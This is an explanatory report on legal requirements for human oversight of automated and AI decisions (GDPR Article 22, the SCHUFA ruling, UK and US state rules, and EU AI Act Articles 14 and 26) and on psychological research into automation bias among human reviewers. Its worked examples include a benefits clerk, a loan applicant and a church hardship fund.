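# Mandatory Human Oversight of AI Systems and Automation Bias, with Application to Spiritual and Pastoral Content

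## What human oversight and automation bias mean, and why laws require a human

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means arrangements for people to check, correct, overrule or stop what an AI system does. Many laws now require it for decisions that affect someone's income, liberty or health. But people who check a machine's output tend to accept it even when it is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias and measured it in flight simulators in the 1990s, long before legislators began to address AI. Oversight and automation bias also matter in settings where few laws apply, such as when a minister reviews a sermon drafted by a chatbot.

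Software that screens welfare claims might compare a claimant's declared income with tax records, score the claim and recommend refusal. A clerk then opens the file as the reviewer, the person who checks the system's output. If she reads the documents and finds that the software counted a one-off payment as monthly income, she can overrule it. If she signs the refusal letter because the screen shows a refusal and forty more files are waiting, she is rubber-stamping, which means approving outputs without examining their substance. The claimant sees only the signed letter and cannot tell whether anyone read the file.

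The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, describes a welfare system of this kind in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The regulator wants such software to refer a case to a person when the case doesn't fit the software's criteria well, for example when income records conflict or the claimant has no documents to prove hardship. It calls oversight "meaningful" when a person's involvement improves the decisions and "effective" when it has a tangible good result, such as preventing harm, so a signature alone meets neither definition.

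### Why lawmakers want a person there

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights as its reason for human oversight, which is fairly narrow. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, sort the arguments from the wider debate that bear on fairness into three groups. First, people can catch a system's errors and biases, which is why police officers review AI analyses of airline passenger records before they investigate a traveller. Second, people can answer for a decision, whereas software has no legal personality, cannot compensate a victim and does not fear a penalty. Third, people can attend to individual circumstances. A teacher who talks to a failing student may learn something that exam scores would not show, such as that the student is caring for younger siblings.

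A fourth reason is the dignity of the person judged. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) treat protecting that dignity as a separate role from correcting the system or taking responsibility for it. Those who drafted Europe's data protection rules in the early 1990s had the related concern that people cannot influence a decision when an institution bases it only on their recorded profile.

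These reasons place different demands on the clerk. To correct errors, she needs the documents, time to read them and enough knowledge of the benefit rules to see where the software went wrong, but she doesn't need to meet the claimant. To be answerable, she needs her name on the file and, in fairness to her, the power to say no. To attend to circumstances, she needs a conversation with the claimant and some freedom to depart from the rule the software applied, which may well make her decisions less consistent across claimants. A hearing may satisfy the demand for dignity even if it changes nothing, because another person listened to the claimant.

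Oversight can therefore serve one purpose and fail another. A back-office auditor might correct hundreds of scores without giving any claimant a hearing. A hurried official who signs everything gives people someone to blame but catches no mistakes. *Humans in the Loop* lists nine possible roles for the human, including stepping in during an emergency and giving reasons that make a decision acceptable to the people it affects. Crootof and colleagues consider it careless simply to add a person, and they advise policymakers to choose deliberately among these roles and to regulate the person and machine together.

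Lawmakers have long known that human reviewers may defer too much to computers. In its *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992), an early draft of EU data protection law, the European Commission warned that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker might give it too much weight and so abdicate responsibility. This concern was a reason to keep people involved in decisions, but it is also a reason not to expect much from their involvement, since the remedy relies on the same people who may defer to the computer.

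### Automation bias in the flight simulator

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka tested that worry in aviation, where autopilots and warning systems had already turned pilots into monitors. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, and an error of commission is following a wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The clerk makes an error of commission when she signs the mistaken refusal. She would make an error of omission if the software overlooked a supplement that the claimant could have received and she did not think to look for it.

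One experiment in the report used 80 undergraduates and a simplified flight task. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The eight trials lasted about eight minutes each and included 100 events in total that needed a response. Half the students worked with an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it recommended something that the gauges or map contradicted.

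Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations. Only one followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six. The students could have caught each mistake by glancing at another part of the screen.

Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68. Its members gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the twelve where the aid failed. (These differences are rough, because Skitka counted any response to the unannounced events, even a wrong one, as noticing.) Relying on the aid was sensible as a general policy, and trusting an accurate system is not bias when nothing better is available. Automation bias is relying on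 a system more than its accuracy warrants, and here participants showed it by following the aid when more reliable evidence was on the same screen. However, a human overseer's job is to catch the machine's mistakes, so the relevant measure for that role is performance on the twelve events where the aid failed.

The participants were students earning course credit, not airline crews, and the simulator was crude. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the work in Aviation Today, nevertheless treated the gap between the two groups as cause for alarm about cockpit design. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays in simulated flights that offered chances for both kinds of error. When the pilots later described how they had made their decisions, they tended to "remember" confirming signs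 that had never appeared. This is a problem for any institution that relies on a reviewer's own account of having checked.

Complacency, a related term, means that an operator monitors a system less closely because things usually go well. It mostly leads to omissions, and some researchers reserve "automation bias" for cases where a person follows wrong advice. Skitka uses "automation bias" for both errors, which suits the study of reviewers better because a reviewer can make either one. In her study, the students without an aid missed almost nothing, so general carelessness does not explain the misses in the group that had one.

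### What produces the bias, and its opposite

Workload is the most familiar cause. A reviewer with a minute per file will use the recommendation as a shortcut, and the EDPS points to aviation research in which time pressure made the tendency worse. Automation may not free up the attention needed for checking. In Skitka's experiment, the aided students found the task as difficult as the others did and reported as much effort.

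When a system rarely makes errors, people come to trust it and get little practice at finding its mistakes. Someone who has read two hundred sound recommendations in a row has some reason to expect the next one to be sound too. But conscious trust cannot fully explain why people follow an aid's mistakes, because the students did so even though they underestimated its accuracy, putting it near 82% when it was about 94%. In a 1983 paper that the EDPS quotes, the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a deeper difficulty. Organisations install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, but then give the operator what she considered the impossible task of monitoring whether it is doing the job well.

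Another explanation is diffused responsibility, the sense that somebody or something else is keeping watch. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both omission and commission, with correlations of 0.44 or higher. In a further experiment, Skitka had 48 students work alone and 96 work in pairs, and the pairs made as many errors as the individuals. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each recommendation made no difference either. Teaching the students about the two kinds of error reduced commissions to 2.59 out of six, from 3.84 under ordinary training, but left omissions unchanged.

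Accountability is one of the reasons for having a reviewer, and the study of pilots gives a hint about its effect. When Mosier and colleagues varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance, behaviour did not change significantly. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only after the fact, and it may simply be that careful pilots also feel responsible. Still, the results suggest that putting the clerk's name on the letter will not by itself make her read the file.

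Even when she is paying attention, she may hesitate to overrule the system. The EDPS notes that operators fear the consequences of overruling a system that later proves right and feel unqualified to challenge it on specialised data. If an agency blames staff for bad overrides but never for bad approvals, staff are safer approving the system's output.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s that simple statistical formulas often predict better than professional judgement, and large reviews of the evidence have since supported them, yet many doctors still prefer their own intuition. Frequent overruling in a benefits office therefore does not prove good oversight. A student who ignored the aid would have avoided its six wrong recommendations but lost its help on the 88 events where it was right. A reviewer has to judge when the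 advice is right and when it is wrong, which is much harder than being suspicious of it.

### The moral crumple zone

Having a human reviewer changes who is blamed for a failure, regardless of how many errors the reviewer catches. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash. That part protects the driver, whereas the operator protects the technology's reputation by bearing the moral and legal responsibility for a failure over which they had limited control.

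Elish's most detailed aviation case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and the pilots had to take control without the usual automatic protection against stalling. One of them pulled the nose up when he needed to push it down. As the angle became extreme, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. The warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze. American news coverage focused on the pilots' loss of control. Elish does not deny that they made errors, but she argues that two of them had spent most of their flying hours monitoring highly automated aircraft, that manual skills decay under those conditions, and that people are bad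 at taking over at the last moment in an emergency. Certification rules nonetheless count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take control, and American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight.

The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Arizona, struck by a self-driving Uber test car, is less clear-cut. According to the EDPS, the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone instead of monitoring the car, which was her only task. But federal investigators also found that the software had misclassified the pedestrian, and that the car's built-in emergency braking did not operate while Uber's software was driving. Within days of the crash, before those findings came out, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver was negligent,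 but the case still fits Elish's account because her negligence so quickly drew attention away from the other causes.

Blame does not always fall on the operator. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not see the malfunction, and by the time the press reported the accidents, investigators had spent months on the case and traced the fault to the manufacturer's software. She infers that crumple zones form most easily right after a highly publicised accident, when the operator appears to have had a chance to intervene.

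The benefits clerk appears to have had that chance every time she signs. Even if her agency gives her forty files an hour and discourages overrides, her signature records that a person approved the refusal. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) approvingly quotes Ben Green's argument that oversight policies "create a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and escape accountability for the harm. The same signature can leave the worker with the blame, which is Elish's concern, and let the agency avoid it, which is Green's.

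## Which decisions may not be left to a machine alone

An organisation that uses AI first has to find out whether the law requires a person to take part in the decision. Often it doesn't, so a shop can let software reorder stock or set prices without anyone checking. Legal duties begin where an automated decision changes someone's rights or seriously affects their life. In Europe, the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It covers automated decisions based on personal data whether or not the software counts as AI, so it can apply to an old-fashioned scoring formula.

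### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision if it is "based solely on automated processing" and has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble describes the term broadly and gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruitment software that works without human intervention. A legal effect is a change in someone's rights, such as the end of a contract or the loss of a benefit. A refused loan may leave the applicant's rights unchanged, but it can still affect her enough for the GDPR's limits on automated decisions to apply.

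The word "solely" in Article 22 causes the most trouble. On a literal reading, any signature would take a decision outside the article. Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in joint guidelines of 2018, which warn organisations against fabricating human involvement. The guidelines require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result and to consider the relevant data. The benefits clerk who signs forty refusals because the screen shows them would not meet that standard. But guidelines are not legislation, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, consider the required level of involvement still unclear. They add that an outsider can hardly ever prove whether a person made the decision.

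A person's position in the process is separate from what she does there. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a compulsory sign-off a "gate", because no decision takes effect without it, however routine it has become. A supervisor who has an hour to veto a refusal is a "switch", because the refusal goes out if she does nothing. Many lawyers read Article 22 as requiring a gate. But a person at a gate also needs information, ability and authority for her involvement to be meaningful, so an organisation cannot show meaningful involvement just by pointing to an approval box in its workflow.

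If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless an exception applies, even if the person affected has not objected. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract with the person, decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, and decisions to which the person has explicitly consented. In each case, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

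This right to human intervention does not require a person to make the initial decision. An online lender that can rely on the contract exception may refuse an application without involving an employee, provided that an employee will reconsider it on request. If the applicant doesn't ask, a person may never review the case.

The exceptions narrow further when a decision uses what the GDPR calls special categories of data, which include data on health and religious belief. The organisation then needs suitable safeguards and either the person's explicit consent or a basis in law that serves a substantial public interest. A religious charity can hardly avoid using such data.

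### When a score is already the decision

The most important ruling on Article 22 is the Court of Justice of the EU's *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates how likely consumers are to repay and sends the scores to banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held and demanded that it erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

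The regional data protection commissioner rejected OQ's complaint in 2020. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court held that producing a credit score counts as a decision under Article 22 when the score plays a "determining role" in granting credit. The concept of a decision was broad enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. The calculation was automated profiling, in which software evaluated personal characteristics to predict behaviour without a person taking part. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score was insufficient, so the score also affected OQ significantly.

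The Court also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the score were only preparation for the bank's decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ this information, because it would not have made the decision. The bank might owe it to her but would generally be unable to provide it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

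The ruling makes a nominal sign-off much less useful as a defence. The Court looked at the calculation, an earlier step that involved no person, so it did not need to examine how carefully the bank's employee had read the file. A later signature at the bank does not change how the calculation was made. Laux and Ruschemeier take the judgment to mean that a decision can count as automated even when the responsible employee has both formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. On their reading, an organisation could meet the human oversight duties in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR.

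That reading goes a little further than the judgment. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about how lenders used the scores. With a different finding, the score might have been one piece of evidence among several. The judgment also gives no numerical threshold for "almost all", so a lender that refuses 80% of low-scoring applicants cannot tell whether the ruling covers its practice.

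The argument about the gap in protection also depended on the applicant, the agency and the bank being three separate parties. It is much weaker against a bank that calculates its own scores, because that bank holds the information that OQ could not get. An applicant refused by such a bank would probably do better to argue that the employee's involvement was token and that the bank's own decision was therefore solely automated.

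A bank that follows a score almost every time because the score is very good has a reasonable defence against a charge of automation bias. That defence does not answer an Article 22 claim, because Article 22 concerns what determined the outcome, and a very good score can determine it as completely as a poor one.

The judgment also did not ban credit scoring. The Court explained in its press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), that the Wiesbaden court still had to decide whether German data protection law contained a valid exception. The Wiesbaden judges had serious doubts, because the German provision regulates the use of scores and not their creation. Without a valid exception, SCHUFA would have no legal basis for its scoring and would breach Article 22.

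### The pending reform has not changed Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It wanted to replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which organisations may make them. Companies could also have relied on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. An online lender, for example, would no longer have had to explain why its contract makes automation necessary when loan officers exist.

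The data protection authorities objected. They wanted to keep the prohibition in principle as the Court of Justice had clarified it, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*, a law firm's summary of their opinion. National governments also seem to have had little interest in the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, reported that the governments' first compromise text appeared to have dropped the Commission's changes to Article 22. The Council of the EU's later *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026) lists the GDPR changes still under discussion in June, including those on breach notifications and scientific research but none on automated decisions.

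The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* summarises the position without mentioning any change to Article 22. Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by 25 October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). Parliament could still reopen the question, but for now Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment apply as before.

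### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its restriction on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction now applies mainly to automated decisions that use special category data, which still need explicit consent or a narrow legal justification.

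The Act also puts into law what the European guidelines only recommend. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. This raises a question in British law similar to the one in SCHUFA, although British courts do not have to follow that judgment.

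The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explained meaningful involvement in its guidance on AI and data protection. It wrote the guidance for the old Article 22 and put it under review after the 2025 Act passed, so some details may change. But the guidance describes the reviewer's job in much more detail than the statute does.

The reviewer should know how the system works, what its limits are, roughly how often it may be wrong, and what her own expertise is supposed to add. In the benefits office, that would mean telling the clerk that the software sometimes counts a one-off payment as monthly income, so she knows to look for that error.

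The reviewer must also be able to act on what she finds. The ICO expects reviewers to have real influence on the decision, including the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation and consider all the available input data, along with other relevant factors. An employee who sees only a score and a "confirm" button cannot do any of this, whatever her job title.

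Those duties take time. The ICO sets no minimum time per case, and a fixed minimum would make little sense when some files take one minute and others take an hour. But an employer can compare the time a clerk has with the time the task requires. If the documents in a typical file take ten minutes to read and the clerk has ninety seconds, she is not considering all the available data.

The guidance also warns that if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. High agreement alone is not conclusive, but the employer must be able to produce other evidence, such as notes that refer to facts outside the score, that reviewers did more than confirm it.

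### American states choose who decides

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 22. States have written narrower rules for particular sectors, and some of these are stricter than European law about who must decide.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers and health plans that use software to judge whether treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, even in part. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may determine medical necessity. That professional must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

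This is a much clearer instruction than "meaningful human involvement". A claims manager would not qualify, even with full authority to overrule the software, and neither would a doctor without the relevant competence. The rule does not stop an insurer from approving treatment automatically, which makes sense if the main danger is a wrongful refusal. It does not cover every patient, because state insurance law generally does not apply to health plans that employers fund themselves. The statute's text does not show whether doctors really review the cases they sign off.

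In September 2026, California enacted a law that requires employers to have a person decide whether to fire someone, rather than leaving the decision to AI alone. An earlier bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025, gives an idea of what the legislature wanted that person to do. If an employer relied mainly on a system's output to discipline or dismiss a worker, SB 7 would have required a human reviewer to examine the output and gather other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, the worker's actual work or interviews with witnesses. The 2026 law may differ from SB 7, so employers should check the statute itself for their duties and when those duties begin.

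California's privacy regulations define human involvement more generally. A person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the business is using automated decision-making and must give people notice and other rights. Larger businesses must apply this definition to significant decisions from January 2027. The regulations cover lending and employment, including dismissal, but generally not non-profit bodies.

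Colorado relies on human review after a decision has been made. Its 2024 AI Act would have let people appeal adverse decisions in areas such as employment, lending and housing, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the Act to June 2026 and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law still lets people ask for meaningful human review of an adverse outcome. A Colorado lender can therefore let software make the first decision, whereas a Californian health insurer cannot let software decide to refuse treatment as unnecessary.

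| Rule | Who must decide | What counts as deciding | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A person, unless an exception applies | Real influence on the outcome; a determining score can itself be the decision | In force, unchanged |
| UK Articles 22A–22D | Software may decide most cases, with safeguards | Meaningful human involvement | In force |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed, competent health professional | Considering the provider's recommendation, medical history and individual circumstances | In force |
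| California law on firing | A person | More than adopting the AI's decision; the statute sets the exact duties | Enacted September 2026 |
| Colorado's AI law | Software may decide first | Meaningful human review on request after an adverse outcome | Replacement law starts January 2027 |

### Working out whether a person must decide

These rules differ, but an organisation can work through them in the same order:

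1. Check whether a law for the sector names a particular decision-maker. If it does, that person must decide.
2. Ask what happens to the person affected. If they lose a right, a job, money they need or something of similar weight, continue.
3. Find the step that settles the outcome. This may be a score that another company calculated before the file reached anyone's desk.
4. Ask whether a person with the necessary information, authority and time influences that outcome, and whether the records would show it.
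5. If nobody does, look for an exception, check for data about health or religion, and provide human intervention on request. If no exception fits, a person has to make the decision.

Suppose a German bank refuses a loan using a credit score bought from an agency. The refusal is significant, and no sector rule in the list above names the decision-maker, so the bank should look at how its loan officers treat low scores. If they refuse nearly everyone below a cut-off, the score is probably the decision, and the agency needs an exception to produce it. If they examine income and spending, and regularly lend to applicants with low scores, the score is more likely to be one input into a human decision. A British bank faces looser rules and can automate the refusal as long as it avoids special category data and offers the safeguards, including review by a person.

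A dismissal is harder to automate in the EU. Suppose a warehouse operator's software ranks workers by speed and recommends firing the slowest. Losing a job is plainly a legal effect. The employer would struggle to show that automation was necessary for the employment contract, since a manager could decide, and workers can rarely give free consent to their employer. So a manager must make the decision, and should look beyond the ranking, because the slowest worker may have spent the month training new colleagues or recovering from an injury. In the UK, data protection law might permit an automated dismissal with safeguards, but the employer would also have to defend it under unfair dismissal law, which tests whether the employer acted reasonably. In California, the 2026 law rules out a dismissal by AI alone.

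Of the three cases, the church charity faces the strictest rules in Europe. Suppose its software refuses an application to its hardship fund for help with rent. The applicant may have no legal entitlement to the money, so the refusal might not have a legal effect. But someone who may lose her home is affected about as seriously as someone who cannot get a loan. The charity has no contract to rely on and probably no law that authorises the automation, and consent from a person in urgent need is doubtful. The form may also reveal her religion if it asks which congregation she belongs to, or her health if illness caused the hardship. These details bring in the stricter rules on special category data, which also apply in the UK. A charity in either place should give the decision to a person who has the application in front of them and the power to grant the money.

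The answer could be the opposite for an American charity. The Californian rules described here cover health insurers, employers and larger businesses, and a hardship grant does not fit easily into Colorado's categories. Unless another law or a condition of the fund applies, the church's own rules determine whether anyone reads the application.

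## What the EU AI Act requires of human overseers

Article 22 of the GDPR can require organisations to involve a person, but it gives little detail about what that person needs to do the job. The EU's AI Act is more specific. It requires companies to build certain systems so that people can oversee them, and the organisations that use those systems to appoint people capable of overseeing them. These duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026, a few days before they were due to start.

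The Act divides responsibility for an AI system between a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system professionally. In the benefits office, the software company is the provider and the agency is the deployer.

### Which systems count as high-risk

The oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems, which face the Act's strictest requirements short of a ban. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of the product it is part of or the purpose it serves.

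The product route covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself a regulated product, if product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, also clarified that software serving only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone. A program that shortens waiting times in a lift lobby is therefore not a safety component, but one that detects a jammed door and stops the lift is.

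The purpose route depends on a list in the Act's Annex III, whose areas include biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Each area contains specific uses, so software is not high-risk just because a school or an employer buys it. The list includes software that grades pupils or assesses benefit claims for a public authority, but not software that draws up a school's timetable.

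Article 6(3) lets a provider exclude a listed system from the high-risk category by concluding that the system poses no significant risk of harm because it meets one of four conditions. One condition covers software that looks for patterns in earlier decisions and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. For example, if a program compares a teacher's finished marks with her past marking and flags essays whose marks look inconsistent, the provider can argue that the teacher has already done the grading.

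Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias could lead her to change the marks just because the program flagged them, and that it is unclear how anyone could prove otherwise. Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so its provision on automation bias would not cover this program. The exception also rests on the provider's own assessment, which no authority checks in advance. The amended Act still requires the provider to document that assessment and register the system, so an authority can ask for the reasoning afterwards.

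The exception never covers a system that profiles people, so most software that ranks job applicants or scores benefit claims remains high-risk.

The Commission is writing guidelines to clarify these boundaries. They were originally due on 2 February 2026, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May. A consultation ran until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026). The final guidelines will not bind the courts, but the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably use them as a starting point.

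### What the system must let people do

Article 14 first requires the provider to build a high-risk system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording, which the July amendment did not change. Oversight must deal particularly with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

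The duty extends to misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Suppose a company sells the benefits agency a score for deciding which claimants to interview first. A busy office might well start treating low scores as grounds for refusal, so the provider should plan for that too.

How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the system, such as a screen that shows the income record behind each recommendation. The provider can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second reading of every refusal.

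Paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The benefits clerk must be able to understand what the software can and cannot do, and to monitor it for anomalies. If refusals double in a week, she should be able to notice and look for the cause. She must be able to interpret the output correctly, which includes knowing whether a score of 70 is a probability or a rank. She must also be able to override a recommendation, or decide not to use the software for a particular claim. She must be able to stop the system safely, which in her office could mean halting all refusal letters until someone has corrected the income calculation.

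The same paragraph requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially with systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, such as the clerk's software. To Laux and Ruschemeier's knowledge, no earlier provision of EU law explicitly mentions a cognitive bias.

These paragraphs do not require the clerk to approve each decision before it takes effect. A system could decide cases itself, with a supervisor watching and intervening, and still comply if that level of oversight suits the risk. Article 22 of the GDPR and sector-specific rules determine whether a person must make the decision.

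The Act sets a separate rule for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, two such guards must each confirm the match before anyone turns him away.

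The requirement to verify separately is sensible, since the pairs in Skitka's study did no better than individuals. Two guards at one screen may each assume that the other is looking carefully. But separate checks can also fail, because a second guard who knows that a colleague has confirmed the system's match has another reason to accept it.

The two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This exception could remove much of the rule's value, since a false match can do the most damage when police or border guards act on it. Under a separate rule, police who use such a system to search recorded footage may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based solely on its output.

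### What the deployer must do

Good design is of little use if the agency gives oversight to a trainee who isn't allowed to disagree with the software. The European Commission's *Article 26* text requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define these terms. For the clerk, competence would include knowing the benefit rules, and authority would include the power to grant a claim that the software recommends refusing. Support could reasonably include enough time and a specialist to consult, although the article mentions neither.

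The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff use it as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The deployer must tell people when a system on the Annex III list makes or helps make decisions about them, so the benefits claimant would be told that software had assessed her claim. Before introducing a high-risk system at the workplace, employers must inform workers and their representatives.

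### The new dates and the weaker literacy duty

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a postponement took effect on 27 July. The European Parliament and Council said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were late. They did not change the text of either article.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems with a purpose listed in Annex III |
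| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The last row matters because the Act treats existing systems leniently. If a system is on the market before the high-risk duties take effect for it, those duties apply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could therefore use a credit-scoring system from 2026 for many years without Article 14 ever applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities do not get this indefinite exemption, but Article 14 may still not apply to the benefits clerk's system for almost four years.

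By August 2027, the Commission must specify where other product laws already give equal protection, and it may limit Article 14 in those cases. This power does not cover the deployer's duties in Article 26.

The amendment also weakened the duty of AI literacy in Article 4, which has applied since February 2025 to providers and deployers of all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk. The duty originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Under the amended article, they only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They need not guarantee any specific level for any individual, so an agency that runs a sensible course has probably complied even if one of its clerks learns nothing from it.

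Article 26 requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to have the necessary training. Once that article applies, the agency cannot justify putting an untrained clerk in charge of oversight by saying that it offered her a course.

### Why awareness may not be enough

Laux and Ruschemeier mainly criticize Article 14 for requiring the provider to enable awareness of automation bias without expressly requiring anyone to reduce it. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this requirement as a duty to give notice. A company might add a paragraph about automation bias to its manual and do nothing more.

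The flight-simulator research gives some support for this worry. The students in Skitka's study followed the aid even after being warned that it could be wrong, and training reduced only one of the two kinds of error. Caseworkers may respond differently from students in a laboratory, but a paragraph in a manual is probably also less effective than a training session.

The European Parliament had earlier been more ambitious. In an opinion that Laux and Ruschemeier quote, it cited experiments on excessive trust in AI and called for safety by design and trained human oversight to "overcome" automation bias. The final Act's recitals omit this passage.

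The Act is also one-sided, because it names automation bias but no other psychological bias, not even the opposite tendency to reject good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Laux and Ruschemeier think the legislators may have preferred overseers who wrongly reject a system's advice to those who wrongly accept it, since rejection at least leaves the decision in human hands. But a clerk who distrusts her software may refuse a claimant it correctly classified as eligible.

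Laux and Ruschemeier's second criticism is that Article 14 binds the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls many other causes of automation bias, including workload, training and the way managers hold staff to account. They therefore read Articles 14 and 26 together and find it plausible that deployers must also enable awareness of automation bias, as far as they control its causes.

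The provider may have some influence over those causes through its instructions, which the deployer has to follow. It could use them to limit how many files a reviewer handles an hour. But it has little commercial reason to do so, because an agency would probably prefer a competing product without the limit. The agency could also point out that Article 26 leaves it free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures.

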